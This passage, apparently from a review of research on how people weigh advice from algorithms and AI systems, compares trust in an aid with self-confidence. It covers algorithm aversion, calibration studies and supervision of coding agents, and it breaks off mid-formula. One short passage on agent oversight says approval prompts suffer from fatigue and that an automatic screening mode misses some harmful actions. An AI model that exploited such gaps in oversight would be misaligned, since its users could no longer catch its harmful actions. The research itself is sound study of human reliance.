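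The weight people give to advice can also depend on how far it is from their own estimate. In Yaniv's second experiment, knowledgeable judges gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice 0.17, while less knowledgeable judges gave advice about half the weight at any distance. The knowledgeable judges may have blamed a large disagreement on the adviser, as people do when they use their own answers to judge an aid. Schultze and colleagues later found that people also give little weight to very close advice, which Yaniv's three broad distance categories could not show.

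*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* proposes that discounting advice protects people. Participants would earn more if they took more advice, but outside the laboratory, trusting others too much can be very harmful. A habit that works well with careless or self-interested advisers would look like a mistake in an experiment with honest ones. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with a single experiment, because the habit may persist even when people know that the adviser has no reason to mislead them.

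### Aversion to algorithms that err

People who discount human advice might discount a machine's advice more, or less. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied this in *Algorithm Aversion* as an all-or-nothing choice, like the coupon choice in the soldier experiments. In their first study, 361 people forecast how well business students had done, using details from the students' applications. They then chose whether their pay for forecasting ten more students would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some practised and got feedback on their own forecasts, some saw the model's forecasts and the true results, some did both, and some did neither.

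People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, because they had seen its errors, even though it forecast better than people did. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the business-school task and 90% to 97% larger in a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Among participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better than the human forecaster, and most of the evidence suggests that they still chose it less often than people who had not seen its forecasts.

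Dietvorst and colleagues found that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err, and they called this algorithm aversion. Other researchers have cited their article as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general, which is a broader claim than the article supports.

### Preference for algorithmic advice

Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice, varied only the description of its source, and found that people gave it more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy a person in a photograph was, then received the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound too low. They gave it an average weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions of romantic attraction.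 When 119 researchers predicted the results of the attraction experiment, they expected people to give the algorithm less weight than the human advisers.

These results are also relevant to egocentric discounting. The participants knew neither the algorithm's reasons nor the other people's, so access to reasons can't explain why they gave the algorithm more weight. They must have expected the two advisers to differ in accuracy, or preferred algorithms for some other reason.

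People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as one random person's estimate and the algorithm's advice as based on estimates from 314 people. Participants gave the human advice a weight of 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been right, and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, when the right weight was nearly 1. They therefore underweighted the algorithm's advice by much more.

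### Can relative trust reconcile the two findings?

Logg and colleagues reused the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, which allows a direct comparison. They told 403 people about the statistical model but showed them none of its forecasts. Half chose between the model's estimate and their own, and half chose between the model's estimate and another participant's. Most people in both groups chose the model's estimate, but the size of the majority differed.

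| Alternative to the model | Chose the model | Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | Confidence in the alternative (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant's estimate | 88% | 3.80 | 2.53 |
| Their own estimate | 66% | 3.72 | 2.86 |

Confidence in the model was about the same in both groups. As relative trust predicts, people chose the model less often when the alternative was their own estimate, in which they had more confidence. The two articles' findings are also consistent for people who have not yet seen any errors. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent.

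Seeing errors lowers people's confidence in the model but hardly lowers their confidence in themselves. These are the average ratings from the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, again from 1 to 5.

| What people had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 3.04 | 2.70 | +0.34 |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 | +0.70 |
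| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 | −0.11 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 | −0.03 |

Relative trust explains much of the apparent conflict. People start with more confidence in an algorithm than in themselves or another person, but they lose that extra confidence when the algorithm makes errors, and they do not regain it even when their own errors are larger.

The second study by Dietvorst and colleagues is an even better test, because it changed self-confidence but left trust in the model almost unchanged. All 206 participants had seen both sets of forecasts. Some earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the others had. They were about as confident in the model as the others were (2.84 against 2.73), but they were more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67) and chose the model less often. A theory based only on trust in the model does not predict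 this.

Two results don't fit the simplest form of the comparison. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. In the logistic curve for Lee and Moray's operators, this corresponds to a positive bias *b*, meaning that people must be clearly more confident in the aid to be as likely to choose it as not. At a given difference in confidence, people who had seen the model err were also less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that a confidence rating may mean less when people have never seen the model at work, or that it may not capture all of people's dislike for a model they have seen err.

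Both articles also share a weakness with the pasteurization plant experiments: participants rated their confidence after making their choice. Someone who has just bet on their own forecasts may rate them higher to justify the bet. This can't fully explain why self-confidence rose with the easier target, unless the target first affected the choice in some other way. But the ratings may exaggerate how closely choices follow the comparison.

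Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes another proposed explanation, that Logg and colleagues asked people to decide for others, while research on aversion asked them to decide for themselves. This may fit the predictions of romantic attraction, but people who guess a stranger's weight are not deciding on anyone's behalf. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people who made a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in various settings were about equally divided, which is hard to reconcile with a strong general preference for either.

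If experts are surer of themselves than other people are, they would be expected to discount advice more. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts more often at work. The professionals gave less weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. When it came from an algorithm, their final forecasts were less accurate than the public's. They may well have known more to begin with, but they discounted advice that would have helped them.

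*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. This fits the idea that people refuse aids to keep control. Wanting to modify the answer could also be statistically sound. In the earlier example, the best estimate is one fifth of the way from the aid's answer to the person's, so a small adjustment gives a better result than using either answer alone.

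### When the answer is a choice, not a number

When the options are categories, such as two diagnoses or "friend" and "enemy", people have to choose one answer because they can't average them. If two answers are equally likely beforehand, and the person and the aid are independent and well calibrated (right as often as their confidence implies), the best choice is always the answer of whoever is more confident. For example, if a person is 70% sure of the first answer and an aid is 80% sure of the second, Bayes' rule gives odds of (0.8/0.2) / (0.7/0.3), or about 1.7 to 1, in favour of the second answer, which is a probability of 63%.

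Choosing the more trusted party is therefore the right rule here, if people apply it to each case separately. In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, a person who followed the aid only on the hard ones did better than either the person or the aid alone. A single rating of trust and a single rating of self-confidence cannot show on which cases to follow the aid.

The judge–adviser procedure may itself change how people use advice, because it asks them for a first answer before showing them the advice. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) notes that showing an AI recommendation only after people have thought about the task may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In everyday use, people often see the recommendation at once, but then someone who gives the same answer as the AI system may have followed it or may have reached that answer alone.

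Tejeda and colleagues (2022) developed a model that infers this hidden reliance by estimating what people would have answered without help. In the model, people keep that answer if it matches the AI system's. If it differs, they switch with a probability that depends on their own confidence and the system's. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people would give the system's answer in 60% of cases when working alone, but give it in 80% when they can see it. They would have disagreed in 40% of cases and must have switched in half of those, so their reliance is 0.5. Repeating this calculation for different levels of confidence shows whether people rely on the system more when they are unsure and it is confident.

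This model describes relative trust for a single answer, though it doesn't require people to calculate the difference between their confidence in the aid and in themselves. Its weak point is the estimate of what people would have answered alone. If seeing the recommendation makes them look less carefully, their own answer gets worse, and the model may treat this reduced effort as a considered decision to switch.

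Kumaran and colleagues (2025) tested how language models respond to advice. They could hide a model's first answer from it, which is impossible with people, who remember what they have just said. Models changed their answers less often when they could see the first answer. Seeing it gave them no new evidence about the question, so better reasons or greater knowledge do not explain the difference. But the models gave opposing advice more weight than supporting advice, whereas people who discount advice usually give too little weight to opinions that differ from their own.

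## Relying on AI advisers and agents

When a person and an AI system disagree about a case, the person's general trust in the system and general confidence in themselves are poor guides to which of them is right. Researchers have tried to help by showing people how sure the system is, estimating how likely the person is to be right, and correcting people's self-confidence. People have also begun to hand whole tasks to AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, and this makes it harder for people to compare the system's reliability with their own.

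### Scoring a single decision

Most of these experiments use the judge–adviser procedure for questions with two possible answers. If the person's first answer matches the AI's, the final answer reveals little about whom the person relied on. If the two answers differ, exactly one is right, and there are four possible outcomes.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
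| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI-reliance |

Incorrect self-reliance is a single instance of disuse, and incorrect AI-reliance is a single instance of misuse. Many papers call them under-reliance and over-reliance, but the terms vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, lists one scheme in which correct AI-reliance is called "beneficial over-reliance".

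*Knowing About Knowing* uses two rates based on these outcomes. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second. Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements scores 30% and 70%. The two rates add up to more than 100% only if people can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

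A cruder measure counts every wrong final answer as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and as under-reliance if the advice was right. By this measure, a person who never looks at the advice and is right 80% of the time has over-reliance and under-reliance rates of 20% each, if their errors are independent of the AI's.

All these measures depend on whether each decision turned out to be correct. Suppose a person is 70% sure of one of two answers, the AI is 90% sure of the other, and both are well calibrated and independent. The AI will be right in 79% of such disagreements, so the person should follow it every time. Yet 21% of those decisions will count as incorrect AI-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* avoids this problem by comparing people's performance with the best that could be achieved using both predictions.

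### Showing how sure the AI is

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gained 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. They practised on 20 cases, then gave their own prediction for each of 40 more before seeing anything from the AI. Some also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. Others had to decide whether to delegate the case without seeing the AI's prediction, which is close to the choice a pump operator faces.

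Participants who did not see the AI's confidence chose its answer about equally often whether that confidence was high or low. Those who saw the confidence chose the AI's answer more often when the confidence was above 80%, even if they had to delegate without seeing that answer. But seeing the AI's confidence did not significantly improve their final accuracy.

The reason is probably that deciding whether to rely on the AI means comparing its confidence with one's own chance of being right. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Cases where the AI was unsure were hard for people too, and on average participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. Someone who kept their own answer because the AI was only 55% sure would therefore usually have chosen an answer that was even less likely to be right.

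Zhang and colleagues suggest that displaying confidence would help more if the person and the AI had different information. They told some participants that the AI did not have the marital status of the person in the census, which was the most important information for the prediction. This did not significantly change how often participants chose the AI's answer. Participants had little reason to rely on the AI less, because it was almost as accurate on test data without this information (83%) as with it (84%).

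### Estimating both chances of being right

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) compared the AI's confidence in each case with an estimate of how likely the person was to be right. First, 293 participants predicted incomes for 20 people without help. A computer used these answers to work out the rules each participant seemed to follow, and participants could correct them. For each new case, the computer applied the rules to similar cases with known answers to estimate the participant's chance of being right.

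Participants judged 20 more cases under one of five conditions. The AI alone was right 70% of the time.

| Help that participants received | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer and both parties' estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer, but only after their own if they were more likely to be right | 76.7% |
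| An explanation, and the AI's answer only if it was more likely to be right | 75.4% |

Using both estimates raised accuracy by three to five percentage points over showing the AI's confidence alone. Only the change in order made a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.027, compared with 0.078 for each of the other two). Accuracy improved because participants followed the AI less often when it was wrong.

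Only one of the three new conditions asked people to compare the two chances themselves. In the others, the computer made the comparison and changed what people saw, so accuracy could rise without any improvement in their judgement. Hiding the AI's answer could also lower accuracy. When the computer considered participants more likely to be right but the AI was correct, those who could not see its answer did worse than those who could.

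### Correcting people's self-confidence

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) report that some users doubted the computer's estimates of their ability. The researchers tried to improve people's own estimates instead. They measured the gap between each person's stated confidence and their accuracy. For example, someone who gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets seven right is 20 points too confident on those answers. If they also give ten answers with 60% confidence and get six right, their average error is 10 points.

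In the first of three studies by Ma and colleagues, 94 people predicted incomes with AI advice. Those with larger calibration errors showed more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). The researchers used the cruder measures of reliance, which count all wrong final answers. People who are bad at the task make more errors and are often overconfident, so these correlations may partly reflect a lack of skill.

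The second study tested three remedies on 241 people who worked without AI. Some had to say why their prediction might be wrong, some could bet on it, and some first completed 20 practice cases with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. All three groups predicted more accurately than a control group, but only the groups that gave counterarguments or got feedback were better calibrated. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their self-confidence as more appropriate than those two groups rated theirs, so people can't be relied on to notice that they need help.

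In the third study, 117 people worked with an AI that showed its confidence and was right 75% of the time. About half had first received the feedback. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they chose the answer with the higher confidence more often than the others did, as they should under relative trust. They also under-relied on the AI less and were more accurate.

But better comparison may not explain much of this gain. The feedback group's first answers were already right 78% of the time, significantly more often than the other group's. They had seen the correct answers to 20 extra cases, so they may have learned the task. Their accuracy did not rise significantly after they saw the AI's advice. When people initially disagreed with the AI, which is when better comparison should help most, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

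Following the more confident party also leads to errors when that party is wrong. The feedback group made fewer errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Good calibration on both sides makes the added errors rarer than the avoided ones but cannot eliminate them, because even a well-calibrated AI is wrong one time in ten when it is 90% sure.

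### Self-confidence that follows the AI's

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing an AI's confidence changes people's self-confidence, which these remedies assume stays the same. In the study, 270 people predicted incomes in three rounds of 40 cases, with AI only in the second. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average stated confidence was 80.4%. Participants alone were right about 64% of the time.

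In the second round, participants' self-confidence moved closer to the AI's confidence, although they reported their own before seeing the AI's answer to each case. Among participants who got no feedback on their accuracy, self-confidence stayed closer in the third round, when the AI was gone. Among those who got feedback, the gap between their confidence and the AI's did not differ significantly between the first and third rounds. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised participants, worked as their equal, or made all the decisions while they watched.

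This drift was harmful for most people. In the second round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence took them further from their true accuracy. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time but 72% confident, and the AI is right 80% of the time. They see the AI as 8 points better than themselves, when it is actually 16 points better. If their self-confidence drifts up to 80%, they will see no difference between themselves and the AI, even though their accuracy and the AI's haven't changed.

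Participants' confidence was also less closely related to their accuracy after they had encountered the AI. In the first round, the more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). In the later rounds, the correlation was close to zero.

The experiment had no group that worked without seeing the AI's confidence, so some of the change may have come from practice. Most people started below the AI's 80%, and practice alone could have made them more confident. Li and colleagues reply that some people who started above the AI became less confident. But people who give unusually high ratings in one round tend to give lower ones in the next anyway. The effect of feedback is better evidence because Li and colleagues assigned feedback at random, though it would restrain growing confidence whatever the cause.

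People adopted the AI's answer more often when it was more accurate than they were. In the condition of Li and colleagues' experiment where the AI acted as an adviser, it was 16 points more accurate than the participants, who adopted its answer in roughly 60% of disagreements. In the 2024 study by Ma and colleagues, which used the same task, the AI was three points less accurate than the participants, and those who had received feedback adopted its answer in only 27% of disagreements. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the cases they used, so this is suggestive evidence at best that relative accuracy explains the difference.

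### Explanations make people follow the AI more

The review *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found that explaining an AI's answers, which might help people tell when it is wrong, had rarely led them to rely on it appropriately and had sometimes made matters worse. Zhang and colleagues had also tested explanations, which showed how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. They found no benefit, but only nine people saw the explanations.

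Newer results are similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations can therefore raise measured appropriate reliance without helping people spot errors. For example, if an AI is right 75% of the time and an explanation makes people follow it in four more cases out of every 100, regardless of whether it is right, they gain three right answers and lose one.

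*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's confidence before they saw the AI's answer. Each additional point of confidence reduced the odds that they would adopt a conflicting answer by about 42%. Someone with an even chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident and a 25% chance if two points more. Self-confidence thus affects reliance from case to case as well as from person to person.

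The participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answer raised their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%, so they would probably have done far better by always following it. Adding explanations left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, though their confidence rose. Greater confidence in a joint decision therefore doesn't show that people have become better at comparing the AI's reliability with their own.

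### What knowledge workers report

Outside the laboratory, people often ask a generative AI system for a draft or summary without first forming an answer of their own, then decide how carefully to check it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work. For each example, participants reported whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took compared with working without AI.

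Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more. The analysis allowed for differences between tasks and between people. In all these examples, the AI's output was already on the screen, so both kinds of confidence seem to influence how people supervise an AI as well as whether they delegate to it. Similarly, operators in John Lee's plant watched a controller more often when they distrusted it.

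Workers also said their work had shifted from producing material to checking it and fitting it to their needs. Those who were confident in their own skills tended to find that critical thinking took more effort with AI, particularly when evaluating and applying its answers. Perhaps they noticed more that needed correcting.

The survey does not establish that confidence in AI makes people think less. People who check an AI's work may find mistakes and lose confidence in it, which would produce the same association. Expertise could also make people both surer of themselves and better able to check. Every example came from a task for which the worker had used AI, so the survey can't show why people kept other tasks for themselves.

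Self-reports partly predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation of 0.43 leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. Critical thinking is probably harder to report accurately than reliance, because people may not remember checking a draft they accepted, or may not realise how little they checked. Lee and colleagues therefore asked about visible signs of critical thinking, such as verifying a claim, but they still measured only workers' perceptions of their own behaviour. These perceptions also do not measure misuse, since a worker who accepts a correct draft without thinking has made no error.

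### How people supervise coding agents

People who use coding agents also have to decide how much control to keep. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default it asks for approval before each action, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Users can also let it act without asking and interrupt it when they see something wrong, which is closer to level 7.

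Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other software built on its models. According to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically about 20% of the time, and people with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work that the agent does between two messages from the user.)

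Experienced users probably supervise the agent differently rather than simply trusting it more, since greater trust alone should lead them to interrupt it less. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing, but someone who no longer approves each action can only interrupt. Experienced users may also be better at recognising when the agent is going wrong, in which case their confidence in their own supervision could have grown along with their trust in the agent.

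The data cannot separate these explanations, because they contain no ratings of trust or self-confidence. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and some may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Anthropic describes the change as a "steady accumulation of trust", but adds that part of it may reflect users adjusting the default settings to their preferences (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reprinted by The Greek Courier, 2026). Many programmers might have used automatic approval from the first day if it had been the default.

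Anthropic also suggests that users give its models less freedom than the models could handle, which would be disuse. Part of the evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that a model could complete tasks that take a person about five hours. According to jc-aiwiki, only about one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than roughly 45 minutes in January 2026. But Anthropic notes that the two figures measure different things, since an agent may finish five hours of human work much faster. A model's success in tests also does not show that a particular user would be wise to let it work unsupervised, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in people delegating more.

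Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that anyone makes a comparison. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93% of agents' requests. The rate could be this high because users check carefully and the agent is good, or because users click without reading. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to approve every few steps will not make them safe. He prefers Anthropic's auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions, although by the figures he discusses it would have missed 11% of harmful ones. Users of this mode have to trust the screening software as well as the agent.

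### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Experience with an aid does not always correct people's beliefs about how much it helps them. For the 2025 paper *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR studied 16 developers working on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

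No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to imagine how long the other way would have taken. Operators who see only the mode they are using face the same difficulty. The developers may also have mistaken less effort for less time. Someone who cares more about effort than time could reasonably prefer AI even if it is slower, but these developers were wrong about the speed.

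The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and to experts working on familiar code. In February 2026, METR reported that a follow-up was difficult to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. AI probably helped less with the remaining tasks, so the new data probably understated its benefit. METR thought that AI had probably begun to speed developers up, but considered the data too weak to say by how much. As more people refuse to work without AI, researchers and the developers themselves will find it harder to learn what developers could achieve alone.

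### When the user can neither check each step nor do the task

When an agent works for hours, users find it harder to judge both its ability and their own. They can't easily predict how reliably it will complete the whole task from how reliably it performs single steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error spoils the result, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A user who watches the first 50 steps would see no error in 61% of cases with the worse agent and in 95% with the better one, so they can learn little from an error-free start about which agent they have. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, which makes them more likely to succeed but even harder to judge from a few steps.

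Self-confidence may also stop being a useful point of comparison. Someone who cannot program will trust almost any coding agent more than themselves, so if they decide by relative trust, they will delegate however bad the agent is. Their real alternatives are hiring a programmer or doing without the program, and rating their own skill does not help them choose between these.

The user's ability to recognise a bad result matters more. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70 tasks out of 100 and the user always accepts good work. If the user recognises half of the 30 failures, they accept 85 results, 15 of them faulty. If they recognise 90% of the failures, they accept 73 results, three of them faulty. A user who could never have done the task may still check the result well, for example by running a program on cases with known answers, but an expert who could have done it may not have time to read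 several hours of work.

Taking over also requires more work than it did in the pasteurization plant, where operators could switch modes easily. A programmer who interrupts an agent after three hours must first find out what it has changed and why. If this takes an hour, it may be sensible for the programmer to let an agent they doubt continue, even if they would have done the task better from the beginning.

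## How well the comparison predicts behaviour

If people choose by comparing an aid with themselves, their relative trust should predict their behaviour better than their trust in the aid does. This is an undemanding test, because trust and behaviour had an average correlation of 0.15 in the results that Patton collected. If half of a group trusts an aid and half uses it, a correlation of 0.15 means that about 58% of those who trust it use it, compared with about 42% of those who don't trust it.

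### What the average correlation hides

The average correlation is slightly uncertain. Patton gives 0.15 in the results and 0.13 in the discussion, and weighting the 25 listed correlations by sample size gives 0.16. These differences are smaller than the differences between kinds of behaviour.

| What people did | Number of correlations | People, counted once per correlation | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
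| Agreed with an aid that reported a target or problem | 10 | 1,506 | 0.16 |
| Agreed with an aid that reported nothing | 9 | 537 | 0.20 |
| Switched the aid on | 6 | 89 | 0.04 |

The last row is closest to the pump operator's choice, but it has by far the least data. Three of its six correlations come from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment and are slightly negative, meaning that operators with more trust in the controllers tended to use them slightly less. With 18 operators, that could easily be chance. The correlation in Muir and Moray's plant was 0.71, but with only six operators, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.97.

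The other two rows depend heavily on a few studies. One publication by Chien and colleagues supplies five of the 25 correlations and half of the total weight. Two of its correlations cover 360 people, and the other three cover groups of 120, which may well be made up of the same people. Patton notes that the average may also be slightly skewed because Wiczorek and Meyer published a significant correlation between trust and one kind of agreement but gave no figure for the other, which was not significant.

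Leaving out self-confidence explains only part of why the correlation is so low. Suppose people acted on trust minus self-confidence and nothing else. If the two ratings vary equally and have correlation ρ, the correlation between trust and the difference is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

If trust and self-confidence ratings vary equally, the correlation between trust and the difference between the two ratings is 0.71 when the ratings are unrelated. It is 0.45 when the ratings correlate at 0.6, about the value Jieun Lee found in the second sample of students. If that difference determined behaviour, trust alone should predict behaviour far better than it does. Either many other things affect what people do, or the ratings measure trust and self-confidence poorly.

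By the same formula, if trust correlates with behaviour at 0.15 only because it is one half of the comparison, the difference between the two ratings should correlate with behaviour at between 0.21 and 0.34.

Trust may be a better guide to how closely people watch an aid. In three results based on eye movements, people who trusted the aid more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But only 41 people took part in those studies. Patton excluded a fourth result, of +0.35, because participants in that study had to click to see more information, which takes more effort than a glance.

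### Early tests outside the pasteurization plant

Riley tested the comparison in the mid-1990s. According to Patton, people used the automation less when they had more confidence in their own skill than trust in the system. Their self-confidence affected their choices even though it poorly reflected their competence, and how accurately they did the task by hand was unrelated to how much they used the automation. Both results fit the theory that people act on what they believe about themselves. However, Riley varied many things at once, so the effect of any one is hard to isolate.

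De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) found the same pattern when people planned routes and could choose whether to use an aid. People chose the aid more often when it was more reliable, but those who planned badly by hand were no more likely to choose it than those who planned well. People who had started with the aid also trusted it less, relative to their confidence in themselves, than those who had started by planning by hand.

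Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) found less support for the comparison when they studied a decision aid that was always present. Patton reports that trust affected whether people relied on the aid but self-confidence did not, and that people who trusted the aid less than themselves did not do the whole task by hand. The second finding contradicts only a strict rule that people always follow the higher rating. On the S-shaped curve from the pasteurization plant, someone whose self-confidence is somewhat higher than their trust will still use the aid some of the time.

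The missing effect of self-confidence is a bigger problem. Patton suggests that relying on an aid that is always on may differ from choosing to switch one on. This is plausible because a person can look at a verdict without giving up their own judgement. Yet in experiments with AI advice that measured confidence in each answer, people who were surer of an answer were much less likely to abandon it when the AI disagreed. A single rating of self-confidence for a whole task may be too coarse to predict when someone will accept an aid's verdict.

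### A warehouse and a hostile ship

Patton ran three experiments with larger samples than most earlier work on discretionary automation. In the first, about 150 undergraduates managed a simulated warehouse. They had three seconds to dispatch each truck once it was full, while also matching package codes on the other half of the screen. An aid displayed "DISPATCH" in red when a truck seemed full, and was right for 13 trucks out of 15. Participants worked with and without the aid, first at one level of difficulty and then at another. After each level, they chose whether to have the aid for one more block.

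Self-confidence exceeded trust most among people who never chose the aid, less among those who chose it once, and least among those who chose it both times. Trust alone separated only the people who never used the aid from everyone else, while self-confidence differed between all three groups. Perhaps people need a minimum of trust before they will consider an aid, and beyond that point their self-confidence matters more.

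In the second experiment, 50 participants recruited online moved their own ship around a screen and tried to work out which of 5 to 20 other ships was following or shadowing it. An aid highlighted suspects and raised the share of correct answers from 26% to 43%. In the last eight trials, participants could switch the aid on or leave it off. The third experiment used the same task with 86 people and 2, 15 or 28 other ships.

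The table shows how much variation each measure shared with use of the aid. The warehouse figures are rough estimates from rank tests, and the others are squared correlations.

| Experiment | Trust | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| Ships, 50 people | 6% | Not reported | 7% |
| Ships, 86 people | 1% | 8% | 10% |

The difference between the two ratings was the best predictor each time, though in the second experiment neither it nor trust was statistically significant. Its correlation with use was 0.27 and 0.32 in the two ship experiments, within the range expected from the review of trust. But it predicted use only slightly better than self-confidence alone, and it left about nine tenths of the variation unexplained. The much better fit in Lee's dissertation came from a model that also included each operator's past use and personal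 bias.

In the second experiment, people's accuracy without the aid hardly predicted their use of it (the correlation was 0.007). Some people kept refusing the aid although they found the hostile ship less than a fifth of the time on their own. They got feedback after every trial, but could not tell from it whether they or the aid had been wrong. In the third experiment, self-confidence had a correlation of 0.34 with accuracy by hand, so people had a rough idea of how well they were doing.

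The comparison between trust and self-confidence does not explain one result from the warehouse study. Participants who had started by hand chose the aid more often than those who had started with it, even though self-confidence exceeded trust by almost the same amount in both groups (1.00 point in one and 1.03 in the other). Patton suggests that doing the task by hand first makes the aid's benefit more obvious, but if people had noticed the benefit, their ratings of the aid should also reflect it.

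### What the difference between two ratings assumes

Subtracting one rating from the other assumes that a point of each is worth the same and that their level doesn't matter. A regression that gives each rating its own weight can test both assumptions. If *p* is the probability that a person uses the aid,

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*SC* + β₃(*T* × *SC*)

Using *T* − *SC* assumes that β₂ = −β₁ and β₃ = 0. If β₁ were zero, people would choose by self-confidence alone. The difference score would still predict their choices because it contains self-confidence, so a researcher who looked only at the difference would wrongly conclude that trust mattered.

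Patton fitted such a regression in the third experiment, at first without the last term. The estimated weights were 0.39 for trust (standard error 0.18) and −0.53 for self-confidence (standard error 0.14). One more point of trust multiplied the odds of using the aid by about 1.5, and one more point of self-confidence by about 0.6. The two weights add up to −0.14, whereas equal and opposite weights would add up to zero. The standard error of this sum is about 0.23 if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. The data are therefore consistent with equal and opposite weights, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate difference in their sizes.

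The second assumption did worse. When the regression included the product of the two ratings, its weight was −0.40 (standard error 0.15), meaning that an extra point of trust made less difference to people who were more confident in themselves. This makes sense, since people who feel certain of doing well have little reason to care how good the aid is. But in the penguin game that Williams and colleagues studied, the departure from simple subtraction went the other way, and self-confidence seemed to matter less when trust was high. The level of the ratings probably does matter, but the two results conflict on how.

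The standard errors may also be too small. Each person in the third experiment gave ratings after more than one block, and two sets of ratings from one person contain less information than ratings from two people. A regression that treats every block as a separate person will overstate the precision of its estimates.

Subtraction also increases the share of random error. When the two ratings vary equally, the reliability of their difference, meaning the fraction of its variation that is not measurement error, is

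(*r* − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

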